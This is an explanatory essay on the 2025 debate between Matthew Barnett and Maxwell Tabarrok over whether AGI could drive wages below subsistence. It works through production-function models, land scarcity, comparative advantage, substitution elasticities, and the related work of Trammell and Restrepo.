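# Matthew Barnett and Maxwell Tabarrok on whether AGI will push wages below subsistence

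## What Barnett and Tabarrok claimed, and when

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that could do the whole range of work that people do. People disagree about how it would affect wages, and at the start of 2025 two writers published opposing views. In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, a post on his blog Maximum Progress, Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) argued that human work would keep its value. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a newsletter issue for the research group Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett (2025) argued that wages could fall too low for a worker to buy enough food.

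Barnett and Tabarrok disagree mainly about whether wages will cover the cost of staying alive, rather than about the older worry that machines will leave people without jobs. A job can exist and still pay too little to live on. Suppose food and shelter cost $30 a day and the best offer for a day's work is $5. Anyone who wants a $5 job can have one, but nobody can live on it. Barnett likewise points out that someone willing to accept an arbitrarily low wage can always find something to do, and that few people would find this reassuring. So a forecast of full employment does not answer his argument.

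### The terms

Barnett defines AGI strictly, as technology that can replace a human worker in every task, including physical work and any new task that people come up with later. Including new tasks matters because people who are relaxed about automation usually say that it creates new kinds of jobs, and under this definition the machines can do those jobs too. In his January post, Tabarrok has a weaker AGI in mind, one that can eventually do any task humans *currently* do. That leaves room for new tasks, and one of his reasons for expecting labor to hold its value is that automation creates them. Part of their apparent disagreement about economics is therefore a disagreement about what the machines will be able to do.

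A subsistence wage is pay that just covers the food and other goods a person needs to stay alive. It is best thought of as a quantity of goods rather than a sum of money, because a worker whose pay halves while food becomes ten times cheaper has moved further above subsistence. But Barnett imagines a population of AIs so large that land becomes more valuable for running computers than for growing crops, which makes food too expensive for a person's wages to cover.

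In standard economics, employers pay workers about the marginal product of labor, which is the extra output from one more unit of labor. Suppose one more baker lets a bakery make forty more loaves a day, after subtracting the cost of the extra flour and fuel. The owner gains by hiring at any daily wage below the price of forty loaves, so competing bakeries bid the wage up to about that price. No employer has a reason to pay more. Barnett uses equations, which the next section explains, to work out what happens to the marginal product of labor when AIs greatly increase the supply of workers.

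The economist Philip Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, distinguishes wages from the labor share, which is the fraction of total output that goes to workers. Total wages are output multiplied by the labor share. In almost every economic model, full automation greatly raises output and greatly cuts the labor share, so wages could rise or fall. If an economy produces 100 units, for example, workers with a 60 percent share receive 60 of them. If output then rises to 1,000 and the labor share falls to 10 percent, they receive 100 units. If the share falls to 3 percent instead, they receive 30, half of what they had before. The evidence about the labor share that Tabarrok uses heavily in January therefore bears on Barnett's claim only in combination with a forecast of output.

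A producer has a comparative advantage in making something if they give up less of other goods to make it than anyone else would. Even a producer who is worse at making everything can have one. In Tabarrok's illustration, a highly skilled person who takes a shift on an assembly line cannot teach at a university during those hours. A less skilled person does not give up university teaching by taking the shift, so they can get the assembly job even if they are slower at it.

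### The order of the posts

Tabarrok's *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* appeared fifteen days before Barnett's post and was a response to someone else, though its title sounds like a rebuttal of Barnett.

L Rudolf L (2024) wrote *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay dated 28 December that circulated on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and its risks. L Rudolf L supposed that AI would strip most human labor of its market value and asked what sort of society would follow. In that society, money would buy results more easily than ever, but people would have less leverage from their work, and hardly anyone could rise by talent and effort. L Rudolf L's underlying worry was political. Societies look after people partly because they need them, and L Rudolf L expected that incentive to weaken while existing powers became more entrenched. Many readers took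 the essay as advice about saving money, and L Rudolf L later added a note saying this was not the point.

On 9 January 2025 Tabarrok disputed the premise that AGI would make human labor valueless, which he observed the blogger Scott Alexander had accepted in an earlier reply to L Rudolf L. He pointed to the long-run steadiness of the labor share, and then to comparative advantage. Less skilled people have spent centuries competing in labor markets with people who are better at every task, and their incomes rose. He argued that AIs would face limits too, because intelligence would never be infinite or free, so they would specialize and trade with humans for the rest.

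Barnett's post followed on 24 January in Gradient Updates, Epoch AI's newsletter. He does not mention Tabarrok. He treats comparative advantage as a common argument among commentators and rejects it in general, because the principle is compatible with any wage, however low.

On 6 February, Tabarrok (2025) answered Barnett by name in *What About The Horses?* The title comes from readers who had asked why people should fare better against AI than horses did against engines. Tabarrok says that Barnett and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz basically agreed with the literal claim of his first post, that labor would not become worthless, but thought it might well become worth less than the cost of subsistence. That is a fair description of Barnett's view, and it shows that the January posts conflict very little, since a wage of one dollar a day is worth something but is not enough to live on.

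Tabarrok therefore has to defend a stronger claim in his February post than he did in January. He now argues that AIs and humans are imperfect substitutes, that technology and investment will raise what humans can produce, and that the people who own AIs will spend their gains on things humans make. He also changes his explanation of past wages. In January he credited comparative advantage with keeping up the pay of less skilled workers as the labor market grew. In February he writes that this "isn't the main part of this story" and gives most of the credit to technological progress and capital accumulation. The change matters because comparative advantage holds whenever producers differ in what they give up to make each good, whatever the state of technology, while progress and investment support wages only if they continue fast enough.

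The day after, Trammell published his analysis of full automation, and Barnett commented on it. Trammell had found that, under his simpler assumptions about technology, wages reliably fall only if machines are very close substitutes for people and output grows by less than the inputs that go into it. Barnett replied that these were almost exactly the conditions in his own post. A reader was puzzled that Barnett had called wages below subsistence fairly likely when Trammell seemed to need an odd combination of circumstances for wages to fall at all. Barnett answered on 12 February that he simply finds the conditions plausible. Trammell declined to take a stand on the likelihood, but added that he might be the more pessimistic of the two, because firms could move their capital away from the uses that make human workers productive. Barnett and Trammell agree on what follows if the conditions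 hold, so Barnett sees the open question as whether they will.

### How strong each claim is

Barnett guesses that there is roughly a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance before 2125. These probabilities are his personal judgment and don't come from the model in his post, which describes how wages could fall. As he words them, they do not assume that AGI arrives, so they include the possibility that it comes late or never. He does not say how likely he thinks that is. He says he has allowed for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer to hire a person. He also expects people to be slow to trust AIs with management and government, which would leave some work for humans for a while.

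Taken at face value, the guesses imply a two-in-three chance that wages stay above subsistence for the next twenty years. Barnett thinks it plausible that faster innovation will push wages up in the short run, even for many years after companies have deployed AGI widely. He is pessimistic about the longer run because he thinks technology cannot improve forever. Once progress slows, he argues, the scarcity of resources such as land and energy will push wages down as the number of AIs keeps growing.

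Tabarrok thinks high wages are the likely outcome but gives no probability. He describes his case as plausible and supported by history but "not a mathematical deduction", and names two ways it could fail. AI might stop getting smarter while robotics advances rapidly, which would produce fairly expensive robots of human-like intelligence that take many jobs without making the world much richer. Or AIs might supply something that humans cannot make and that takes up most of people's incomes, such as status goods in a virtual world where everyone spends their time. He considers both possible but unlikely.

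Over a twenty-year horizon, Barnett and Tabarrok disagree less than their titles suggest. They disagree more about the far future, and Tabarrok does not answer Barnett's main argument about it. *What About The Horses?* quotes Barnett's concession that innovation could more than offset the downward pressure on wages, but it does not discuss what happens once innovation runs into physical limits.

### Wages and welfare

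Barnett's forecast is about wages. He does not predict that people will starve, because they can live on other income such as dividends, government payments or charity. For this reason, he describes his overall outlook as "broadly optimistic". Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, complained that Barnett had saved this clarification for the last two paragraphs, after repeated references to wages too low to buy food. The complaint about presentation was reasonable, but it doesn't affect the economic argument. The page now has a note near the top explaining that Barnett is forecasting low wages, not starvation.

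Barnett returned to the distinction in October 2025. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that full automation will make wages collapse while making most people vastly better off. Trillions of digital workers and robots would multiply output, and humans would receive the proceeds as owners and citizens. Even a small holding of shares or property would probably pay for a comfortable retirement. They compare this to the decline of child labor. Farm families once needed their children's work, but mechanization made them rich enough to do without it, and societies then built schools and outlawed child labor.

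Mechanize, which published the essay, has the stated goal of bringing this future about as soon as possible, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. That is a reason to examine the essay's confident passages closely, though it doesn't refute them. Barnett and colleagues open by writing that economic theory suggests full automation will make wages collapse. Barnett had agreed with Trammell in February about the conditions such a result needs, but the essay omits them. Barnett and colleagues also claim that machines could not take most people's jobs without generating massive gains in GDP. Tabarrok's expensive robots are a counterexample, at least in principle.

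The main objection is that people who own nothing would depend entirely on what others choose to give them if wages no longer supported them. Barnett and colleagues concede that such people may live dreary lives and perhaps even starve, but judge the risk quite small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies". They point out that public social spending in developed countries rose from under 10 percent of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 percent in the twenty-first. They add that the rich have never managed to abolish progressive taxation, which suggests that their political power is limited. They also calculate that if US GDP and tax revenue both rose tenfold, the government could pay everyone aged 18 or over more than $150,000 a year.

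That calculation makes a large assumption, that government revenue will keep pace with GDP. Governments now raise much of their revenue by taxing wages, so if wages collapsed, they would have to tax capital far more heavily than they do today. The record of rising social spending offers limited reassurance because it comes entirely from a period when states needed their people's labor. L Rudolf L had doubted that states would stay generous once that need was gone. Trammell is more hopeful because taxing robots doesn't discourage work, as taxing productive people too much can, so full automation would remove one reason societies now tolerate inequality.

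In the essay, Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to Qatar's citizens and AIs to its migrants. Migrants make up about 94 percent of the workforce there, while citizens, the other 6 percent, are the only people eligible for most welfare benefits. But legal status in a rich state protects Qataris, and most of the world's people do not live in high-income democracies. Someone with no assets in a poor country would have no claim on the taxes that a rich country collects from its machines. Barnett himself had written in January that people might eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. Today a person who loses everything can usually still find work that pays for food, but that would no longer be true if wages fell below subsistence.

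## The model in which wages fall, and why comparative advantage sets no floor

Barnett reaches a wage too low to buy food by starting from the Cobb-Douglas production function, a formula economists commonly use to relate an economy's output to what goes into it:

Y = A · L^a · K^b

Y is total output, L is labor, and K is capital, such as machines, buildings and roads. A is the level of technology. If A doubles, the same workers and machines produce twice as much. The exponents a and b are positive numbers that measure how strongly output responds to labor and capital. If a = 0.6, for example, 1 percent more labor raises output by about 0.6 percent.

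The wage is the marginal product of labor, which in this formula is

wage = a · A · L^(a−1) · K^b

Better technology raises the wage, and so does more capital, because each worker then has more equipment. More labor lowers the wage, because a − 1 is negative.

### AIs as extra workers

Barnett counts AGI as labor. If AIs can do everything a worker can do, adding a billion of them has the same effect in the formula as adding a billion workers. With illustrative values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, ten times the labor with the same capital cuts the wage by 60 percent, even though total output roughly quadruples. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage returns to its original level.

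In this version, whether wages fall depends on whether capital keeps up. Barnett thinks it might not at first. Doubling the American railroad network would take years of planning and permits, while the world's compute doubles every few years. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) gives a more recent and faster figure. The computing capacity of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for six years, a pace at which it grows tenfold in under three years.

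But labor would have to grow enormously relative to capital. Suppose a worker earns $200 a day and food costs $8 a day. The wage would have to fall to a twenty-fifth of its level before it stopped covering food, and with capital unchanged that would take 3,125 times as much labor. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, if AI software were as efficient as the brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, so reaching 3,125 times as much labor would require the AI workforce to grow about a millionfold. At the recent pace that would take around 17 years, so it could happen by 2045. It is much harder to believe that the rest of the capital stock would stay the same size, since a millionfold increase in computers would itself need new factories and power stations.

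In the example, ten times the labor also makes each machine about four times as productive, and Tabarrok pointed out in February that such returns would attract investment until wages recovered. Barnett concedes much of this. He calls the simple version of his argument "imprecise and potentially misleading", because AIs would help build infrastructure and do research, so labor, capital and technology would all grow together.

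### Adding land

If everything could grow together, wages would have no reason to fall. Barnett explains this with a thought experiment in which someone makes an exact copy of the Earth, with all its workers, tools and fields. Two Earths produce twice as much as one, and each worker on either of them produces what they did before. But nobody can copy the land. Barnett therefore adds it to the formula as a fixed resource, W:

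Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c, with a + b + c = 1

If a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, again as an illustration, multiplying both labor and capital by ten on the same land cuts the wage by 21 percent. A 26 percent improvement in technology would offset that. With no change in technology, labor and capital would have to grow ten-billion-fold to cut the wage to a tenth of its original level.

The force is real but weak while land's share of income is small, and the true share is smaller than in the example. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, found that natural resources of all kinds earn less than 5 percent of the world's income. That share has shown no trend over half a century in which the human population doubled. With a share of 5 percent, a tenfold expansion would cut wages by only 11 percent. Trammell and Korinek also doubt that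 resources will seriously constrain growth in the foreseeable future, noting that people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. First, Eden and Kuruc expect the share to stay low partly because they expect the population to stay near its historical range, which is reasonable for humans, but an AI workforce could leave that range within a few years. Second, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives land the same share of income however scarce it becomes, because it assumes producers can always manage with a little less land. If that were literally true, then with the example's 10 percent share, ten billion fully staffed factories could operate where one stands today, and each would still produce a tenth as much as that one does.

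Land may be harder to replace than the Cobb-Douglas formula assumes. Wilde (2012), in *How Substitutable are Fixed Factors in Production?*, used the timing of plagues in pre-industrial England to study what happened when labor suddenly became scarce. He estimated that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other inputs can stand in for land, was significantly below the Cobb-Douglas value of one. If land starts with 10 percent of income and the elasticity is 0.5, a tenfold expansion of labor and capital cuts the wage by 72 percent, compared with 21 percent under Cobb-Douglas, and raises land's share to more than half. The wage falls to a tenth of its starting level after an expansion of about 23-fold, rather than ten-billion-fold.

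The 0.5 is an assumption, and medieval farming is a poor guide to an economy of data centers. Wilde also found that crowding encouraged people to invent ways of saving land, which partly offset the scarcity. Still, the model's predicted effect on wages ranges from "barely noticeable" to "catastrophic" depending on a number nobody has measured for an AI economy.

### When innovation slows

With a 10 percent land share, technology has to improve about a tenth as fast as labor and capital grow for wages to hold steady. Barnett is optimistic about the short run because he expects technology to improve faster than that, as more AIs do more research. Eden and Kuruc find a similar effect for people. In their calibrated model, a slightly larger population raises income per person because the benefit of extra ideas outweighs the effect of having fewer resources per person.

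Trammell and Korinek give a reason to be less optimistic even about this period. Better technology makes AIs more profitable, so investors build more of them until one more AI earns only the return they require. The same process limits the wages of people who are perfect substitutes for AIs. In their model with fixed land, steady improvement in technology leaves wages flat while output keeps growing. If the improvements apply only to machines, wages fall. A 26 percent rise in A would therefore offset the fall in wages in the earlier example only until the AI workforce expanded in response. But flat wages need not be below subsistence, and the theory does not determine the level at which they would settle.

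In Barnett's second period, physical limits slow innovation. He notes that productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The comparison is loose, because output is a sum of values rather than a count of objects, and one television broadcast can entertain millions of people without requiring more stages. Food production is still limited by the sunlight a field can catch. Barnett seems right that growth in A must eventually slow, and that adding more AIs and capital to the same land will then lower wages.

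His calculation shows that a limit exists, but it gives no date. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, show how hard it is to estimate one. They study waste heat, the heat that all energy use eventually gives off. If energy use keeps growing at 2.3 percent a year, this heat makes the Earth uninhabitable in about 300 to 400 years. With no population growth and recent trends in income and efficiency, it takes 1,500 to 2,000 years. Under other plausible assumptions, it never happens in their model. They consider a human population that stays on Earth. An AI economy could postpone the problem by moving its industry into space, or reach it sooner by growing much faster. If energy use grew by 20 percent a year, the thousandfold increase behind the 300-year estimate would take less than 40 years.

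Jason Crawford found this part of Barnett's argument absurd. He wrote that by the time humanity has exhausted the possibilities of physics, it will have colonized the galaxy, people will be functionally immortal, and technology will meet every need at once. He thinks it makes no sense to worry about wages in such a world.

This is a fair reply to the most distant version of the forecast, though it assumes that everyone would share in the abundance. It does not address Barnett's 1-in-3 estimate for 2045, which depends on AIs multiplying faster than railways and factories. That could happen with technology nowhere near its limits. Even the long-run decline could begin well before technology reaches its limits, because wages start to fall once innovation is too slow to offset scarcity. The weakness of the 2045 estimate, as already described, is that it requires capital to lag very far behind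 for a long time.

### A worker who doesn't eat

In an economy with only human workers, hunger sets a floor under wages. If pay drops below the cost of food, some workers starve, labor becomes scarcer and pay rises again. Barnett argues that AGI removes this floor. Owners will keep adding AIs as long as each one earns more than it costs to run, whether or not a human could live on the same pay. The wage for a given amount of work can then fall to the cost of having an AI do it, which Barnett thinks is mainly energy.

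One of Tabarrok's critics on LessWrong illustrated this with energy use. A human needs about 100 watts to stay alive, which is around 2,000 food calories a day. If an AI that is better than the best humans at everything could run on 10 watts, the energy that keeps one person alive could run ten of them, and no employer would pay a person enough to eat.

The 10-watt figure is a guess about future hardware, but the argument holds without it. As Barnett points out, people get tired, lose concentration and forget things, so an AI using as much energy as a person would still get more done. People also have to get their energy from food, which costs more than electricity. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, 100 watts of electricity costs 36 cents a day, and nobody in a rich country can buy a day's food for that.

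The critic called the 100 watts a biologically imposed minimum wage. That is a little misleading, because people with dividends or a pension would keep working at wages that would starve anyone with no other income.

### What comparative advantage does and doesn't settle

Humans will always have a comparative advantage in something, as people often reply, but we can infer little about their pay from this. An example with only two kinds of work shows why.

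| | Reports per hour | Deliveries per hour | Reports given up per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Human | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is a hundred times better than a human at reports and ten times better at deliveries. It gives up five reports for each delivery it makes, while a human gives up half a report. So the economy produces more if the human makes the deliveries.

If there are more deliveries than people can handle, AIs make some of them too, and customers will pay a human no more per delivery than an AI charges. A human makes a tenth as many deliveries per hour as an AI, so the human's hourly wage is a tenth of the AI's hourly rent. The human earns $20 an hour if an AI rents for $200 an hour, but only 10 cents an hour if it rents for $1.

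The table is the same in both cases, so the human has the same comparative advantage and the same job, but eight hours' work now earns 80 cents, and food costs $8 a day. A tenth of the price of an AI hour is also the most the human can earn per hour. If people could handle all the deliveries themselves, competition among them could push their hourly pay down to as little as a hundredth of that price, where they would earn as much writing reports. Comparative advantage ties the human wage to the price of AI, but it sets no floor under that price. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) derives a more general link between wages and the cost of computing.

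The human's rate of two deliveries an hour depends partly on having a van, which the example takes for granted. *Wages under superintelligence*, an essay responding to economists' recent work on the subject, describes a future in which AIs get more out of every machine than people do, so they can outbid people for equipment. People would then earn only what they could without it. A courier on foot might manage one delivery every two hours, which would cut the 10 cents to 2.5.

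The 10-cent wage would mean hunger only if food stayed expensive while labor got cheap. But if AI labor costs $1 an hour instead of $200, AIs will also plow fields, drive trucks and stock shelves, so food should become cheaper too. If its price also fell by a factor of 200, a day's food would cost 4 cents, and a person could earn it in 24 minutes, exactly as before. Barnett's argument therefore needs AIs to bid up the price of land, which can keep food expensive however little the farm work costs.

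In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics blogger Noah Smith made the best-known case that comparative advantage could keep pay high. He grants that AI may become better than people at everything, but argues that AI needs compute, which will always be limited, and people don't. In his example, one unit of compute could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Taking the AI away from engineering would be wasteful, so the human sees the patients.

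This is the $200 case from the delivery example, in which AI time is too valuable to spend on work that people can do. That holds only while computing power stays scarce. If chipmakers kept adding computing power until the last unit earned only $50 an hour in any job, the human doctor, who does a fifth as much work in an hour, could charge no more than $10 an hour. Smith replies that abundance is no threat, because more AI makes society richer and the extra spending raises the value of AI's best uses. But whether an additional hour of AI gains or loses value as AIs multiply depends on returns to scale, and with a fixed resource and slow innovation, it loses value.

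Smith's argument about chips is better. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making compute hard to produce. People compete with AI for land, but not for chip-making equipment. The difficulty of making chips helps explain why compute is scarce at any given moment, though the amount of compute has still doubled every ten months.

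Charles Dillon makes the opposite case in *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, arguing that comparative advantage shows who should do which task, "not what anyone gets paid". He was responding to an online tool that illustrates the principle, rather than to Smith, but his point applies to both. Around 20 percent of people in Africa are undernourished, he notes, and a billion people there can't afford a healthy diet, even though they have comparative advantages like everyone else. Dillon adds in a footnote that people who argue about this nearly always disagree about what AI will be able to do, rather than about economics. That seems too quick, because even if machines can do everything, as Trammell and Barnett both assume, the effect on wages still depends on how scarce land is and how fast technology improves.

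Smith never claimed that comparative advantage guarantees a floor under wages. His original essay warned that if AI's owners bid up the price of energy far enough, people might be unable to afford fuel or even food. As a smaller precedent, it cited the Colorado River, where agribusiness takes most of the water and sometimes leaves nearby households short. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he opened with this danger and called for laws to keep data centers from using too much land and energy. In the delivery example, such a limit would help workers by keeping both AI hours expensive and food cheap. It would also reduce the number of AIs and the output that Barnett expects people to live on if their wages fail.

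## Models in which wages hold up or rise

In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok suggests three things that might hold wages up even if comparative advantage sets no floor under them.

### Tabarrok's three arguments

Barnett's formula adds AIs to the labor supply as if they were extra people. Tabarrok objects that this makes AIs and humans perfect substitutes, which is a stronger assumption than it sounds, because AIs could do every job better than people and still not be perfect substitutes for them. One AI would have to replace the same number of people in every job, so if it did the work of ten software engineers, it would also have to do the work of ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. An AI that could replace 1,000 engineers but only two economists would not be a perfect substitute. Tabarrok expects AI to be uneven in this way, and cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that some tasks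 that are hard for people, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers, are trivial for machines, and the reverse.

When AIs' lead over people varies between jobs, a person who takes a job where the lead is small frees AIs for jobs where it is large. With more AIs, an extra human worker therefore adds a larger quantity of goods. Tabarrok admits that this does not guarantee higher wages, because AIs may make those goods so plentiful that their prices fall by more than people's output rises.

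He therefore adds technology and capital to his argument. Food has become far cheaper, yet farmers still make a good living, because modern equipment lets each of them grow much more. He expects AI to produce many more such inventions, and a growing AI workforce to attract investment in capital that people can also use. But a tractor raises a farmer's output because it needs a driver, and one that drives itself makes food cheaper without making the farmer any more productive.

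Tabarrok's third argument is that people will spend most of the extra income from automation on whatever AIs have not made nearly free. Google made many research tasks almost effortless, but people spend very little of the resulting income on Google itself, and spend it instead on health care and restaurant tips. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease. When some industries become much more productive, the others become relatively expensive and take up more of people's budgets. Tabarrok also expects people to find new roles, such as running research labs or companies staffed by AIs.

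This argument is persuasive if machines can't wait tables. Under Barnett's definition, AGI could do that and run the companies too, so diners would pay extra for a human waiter only if they preferred humans. Tabarrok mentions this preference, along with status seeking and legal barriers, but expects people to keep their economic value even without them. If AGI arrives in Barnett's sense, the argument about spending depends mostly on the preference for humans.

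### How easily one worker replaces another

Tabarrok supports his first argument with evidence about people. The elasticity of substitution applies to types of workers as well as to land, and it is infinite for perfect substitutes. He puts it at "just under 2" for high-skilled and low-skilled workers. He reasons that if high-skilled workers are not perfect substitutes for other people, AIs are unlikely to be perfect substitutes for people either.

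The Cleveland Fed's *Demand for College Labor in the 21st Century* (2025) illustrates the elasticity with an example in which graduates grow from a third of the workforce to two-thirds. With an elasticity of 1.5, their pay relative to other workers' falls by 60 percent. With an elasticity of 5, it falls by only 24 percent, because employers readily use graduates in place of other workers. With an elasticity of 2, it would fall by half.

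Tabarrok's figure matches the older literature. In *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought*, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues collected 729 estimates from 76 studies and found a mean of 1.9. After correcting for biases in that literature, they put the true US value at 0.6 to 0.9. But in the published version, *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (2024), they arrived at a mean of 4, with a lower bound of 2. The correction changed direction between drafts, which is a reason not to trust any single estimate too much.

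Other evidence favors a higher figure. Bils, Kaymak and Wu (2024), in *Labor Substitutability among Schooling Groups*, used worldwide trends in education, pay and GDP to derive a long-run lower bound of about 4. Following their work, the Cleveland Fed commentary uses 5. It argues against 1.5 because that figure would imply that college graduates have become 48 times more efficient relative to other workers since 1963. The figure may also change over time. Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025), in *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, found that American college graduates and high school graduates have become easier to substitute for each other.

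So Tabarrok's figure is probably too low, perhaps by half. His conclusion still holds, since 4 or 5 is far from infinite, but workers benefit less. For example, suppose each worker alone would produce 1 unit, and machines are added that could produce 10,000 units per worker by themselves. In the standard formula with constant returns to scale, the wage rises from 1 to 101 if the elasticity is 2, but only to 10 if it is 4. With perfect substitutes, it stays at 1. The elasticity estimates all concern people, and nobody has measured the elasticity between people and AGI.

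### Copies and prices

Several readers of Tabarrok's post thought he was measuring the wrong thing. One pointed out that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while another AI worker takes about 20 minutes. Another said that a buyer only needs to know which of two products does the job more cheaply, not whether they are perfect substitutes. An employer who needs an economist will choose the AI from Tabarrok's example whenever it costs less than two human economists, regardless of its thousandfold advantage in engineering.

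They are right about the employer, but human economists can respond by charging less than half the price of an AI. Uneven abilities help them, because they can earn almost half as much as an AI instead of a thousandth as much. Still, half is a fixed fraction, like the courier's tenth in the delivery example, so if copying drives down the price of AI work, human pay falls with it. Once there are enough AIs to work in every occupation, adding more no longer frees anyone to specialize. Tabarrok's argument from specialization is therefore strongest while AIs are scarce. AIs could stay scarce for a while, because every copy needs compute, and the 20 minutes is only the time it takes to start a copy on hardware that already exists.

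### Whether AI is labor or capital

Jason Crawford asked why Barnett counts AI as labor. Companies buy AI to get work done, as they buy looms and trucks, so it could just as well go into the formula as capital. More capital raises wages in that formula, so treating AI as capital would reverse Barnett's prediction. That treatment would also fit the industrial era, when power looms replaced weavers and shipping containers replaced dockworkers while wages rose.

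But capital raises wages in Barnett's formula because machines there cannot produce anything without people. That assumption reasonably describes looms, which needed operators, but not a machine that can also do the operator's job, even if accountants would still count it as capital. Crawford recognizes that people expect this time to be different because machines could fully replace workers. He replies that this will happen gradually and unevenly, with human doctors lasting much longer than call-center workers, and that people will move up into management and then ownership. That may be a good forecast of the transition, but it leaves open what wages will be at the end of it.

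In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell counts AIs and robots as capital, as Crawford wanted, and finds that wages can still rise or fall. The outcome depends on how closely the machines can substitute for people and on the economy's returns to scale.

### When full automation raises wages

Trammell assumes that machines can produce everything without human help, that they become abundant, and that technology does not otherwise change what people can do. Partial substitutes here are machines that can produce output without people but produce a little more with them. In his simpler cases, where all workers are alike and all capital is alike, the effect on wages is as follows.

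| Returns to scale | Partial substitutes | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | Could rise or fall | Fall |
| Constant | Rise | Could rise or fall |
| Increasing | Rise | Rise |

The economy in which wages rose from 1 to 101 is an example of partial substitution with constant returns. Labor's share of output there falls to 1 percent, even though wages rise. With perfect substitutes and decreasing returns, wages fall as the workforce grows. If output grows with the square root of the total workforce, having 10,000 times as many workers cuts the wage a hundredfold.

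Trammell argues that, under constant returns, people could still earn a decent wage even if a robot could do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, because the kilowatt-hour may become expensive. If it can do a person's work, it is worth about as much as that work, and the owners of power plants will charge accordingly. A robot that lowers wages in one occupation does not necessarily lower them everywhere, because a single industry can be overcrowded when the whole economy is not.

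If robots are perfect substitutes for workers and returns to scale are constant, the effect on wages is still open because it depends on how much capital each robot requires. Trammell starts with Barnett's simple formula, in which workers use equipment, and adds robots that can do whatever a worker does. Firms divide their capital between robots and equipment until both earn the same return. If the exponent on capital is 0.4, each worker, human or robot, ends up with equipment worth two-thirds of the cost of a robot.

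If a robot costs $150,000, each worker ends up with $100,000 of equipment. If a robot takes 1,000 times less capital and costs $150, each worker ends up with only $100 of equipment, because buying another robot pays better than giving existing workers better tools. The wage is proportional to equipment per worker raised to the power 0.4, so it falls about 16-fold, from $200 a day to $12.60, which still covers the $8 of food in the earlier example. Robots would have to cost about $48 to bring the wage down to $8. If they cost $300,000 instead, workers would end up with more equipment and the wage would be 32 percent higher than at $150,000. The result depends on the price of robots relative to other equipment, so wages would not fall if all machines became cheaper together.

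Wages can also fall under constant returns when investors can choose between fully automated production and production that uses people. If automated factories improve rapidly and the tools people use do not, investors move their capital to the factories. With the same exponent, a thousandfold improvement in automated production alone cuts the wage from $200 a day to $2. If technology improves equally fast in both kinds of production, wages rise, and there is some slower rate of improvement in the tools people use at which wages stay the same. The total capital stock can grow greatly while the part people work with shrinks, which is a problem for Tabarrok's argument about capital.

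Trammell shows that when people cannot switch occupations, full automation can raise pay for one group of workers while lowering it for almost everyone else, even if machines are only a partial substitute for labor as a whole.

When Barnett commented that they agreed on the conditions, Trammell replied that the case of capital with different uses mattered too. Trammell thinks the scarcity of natural resources has only a weak effect at present, and he treats constant returns as a reasonable approximation "as long as we're not too far from current margins". An economy with trillions of AIs could be very far from current margins. But his examples suggest that Barnett relied on land more than he had to. Wages could fall even where land is plentiful, if robots become cheap or investors stop putting money into tools for human workers.

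### A proof that total wages rise

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that AI can do all valuable work given enough compute, and that compute keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must keep increasing for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which the economy can grow without. He considers energy production, logistics and science likely bottlenecks, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary. In his model, AIs eventually take on all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but may leave some supplementary work entirely to people.

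Restrepo explains that comparative advantage doesn't require AIs to leave any bottleneck work to people. When one trading partner is far larger than the other, it can make both goods and set their relative price.

Pay then depends on the compute a worker saves. If replacing a nurse for an hour would take $30 of compute, the nurse earns $30. People earn the most doing whichever of their tasks would take the most compute to replace, so the uneven abilities Tabarrok describes help them. Moving to work that hasn't been automated would not raise their pay above this limit, because firms would automate that work once pay exceeded the cost of the compute. Output keeps growing with compute while wages level off, so labor's share of income falls toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain, and of 10^54 for all computers in the very long run. On those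 figures, all human brains together would account for less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the total.

Yet Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their pre-AGI level. Suppose 1 percent of workers, with a representative mix of skills, moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people did before. With constant returns, they would produce 1 percent of the old economy's output, which equals 1 percent of the old wage bill. The rest of the economy would lose what they had been contributing, which equals their current wages. A competitive economy already gets as much output as it can from its workers and computers, so the move cannot increase total output. These workers' current wages must therefore be at least 1 percent of the old wage bill.

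This applies to workers as a group, and some could still lose. In Restrepo's model, pay for a skill can drop suddenly when progress in software lets AIs take over the last task that only people with that skill could do.

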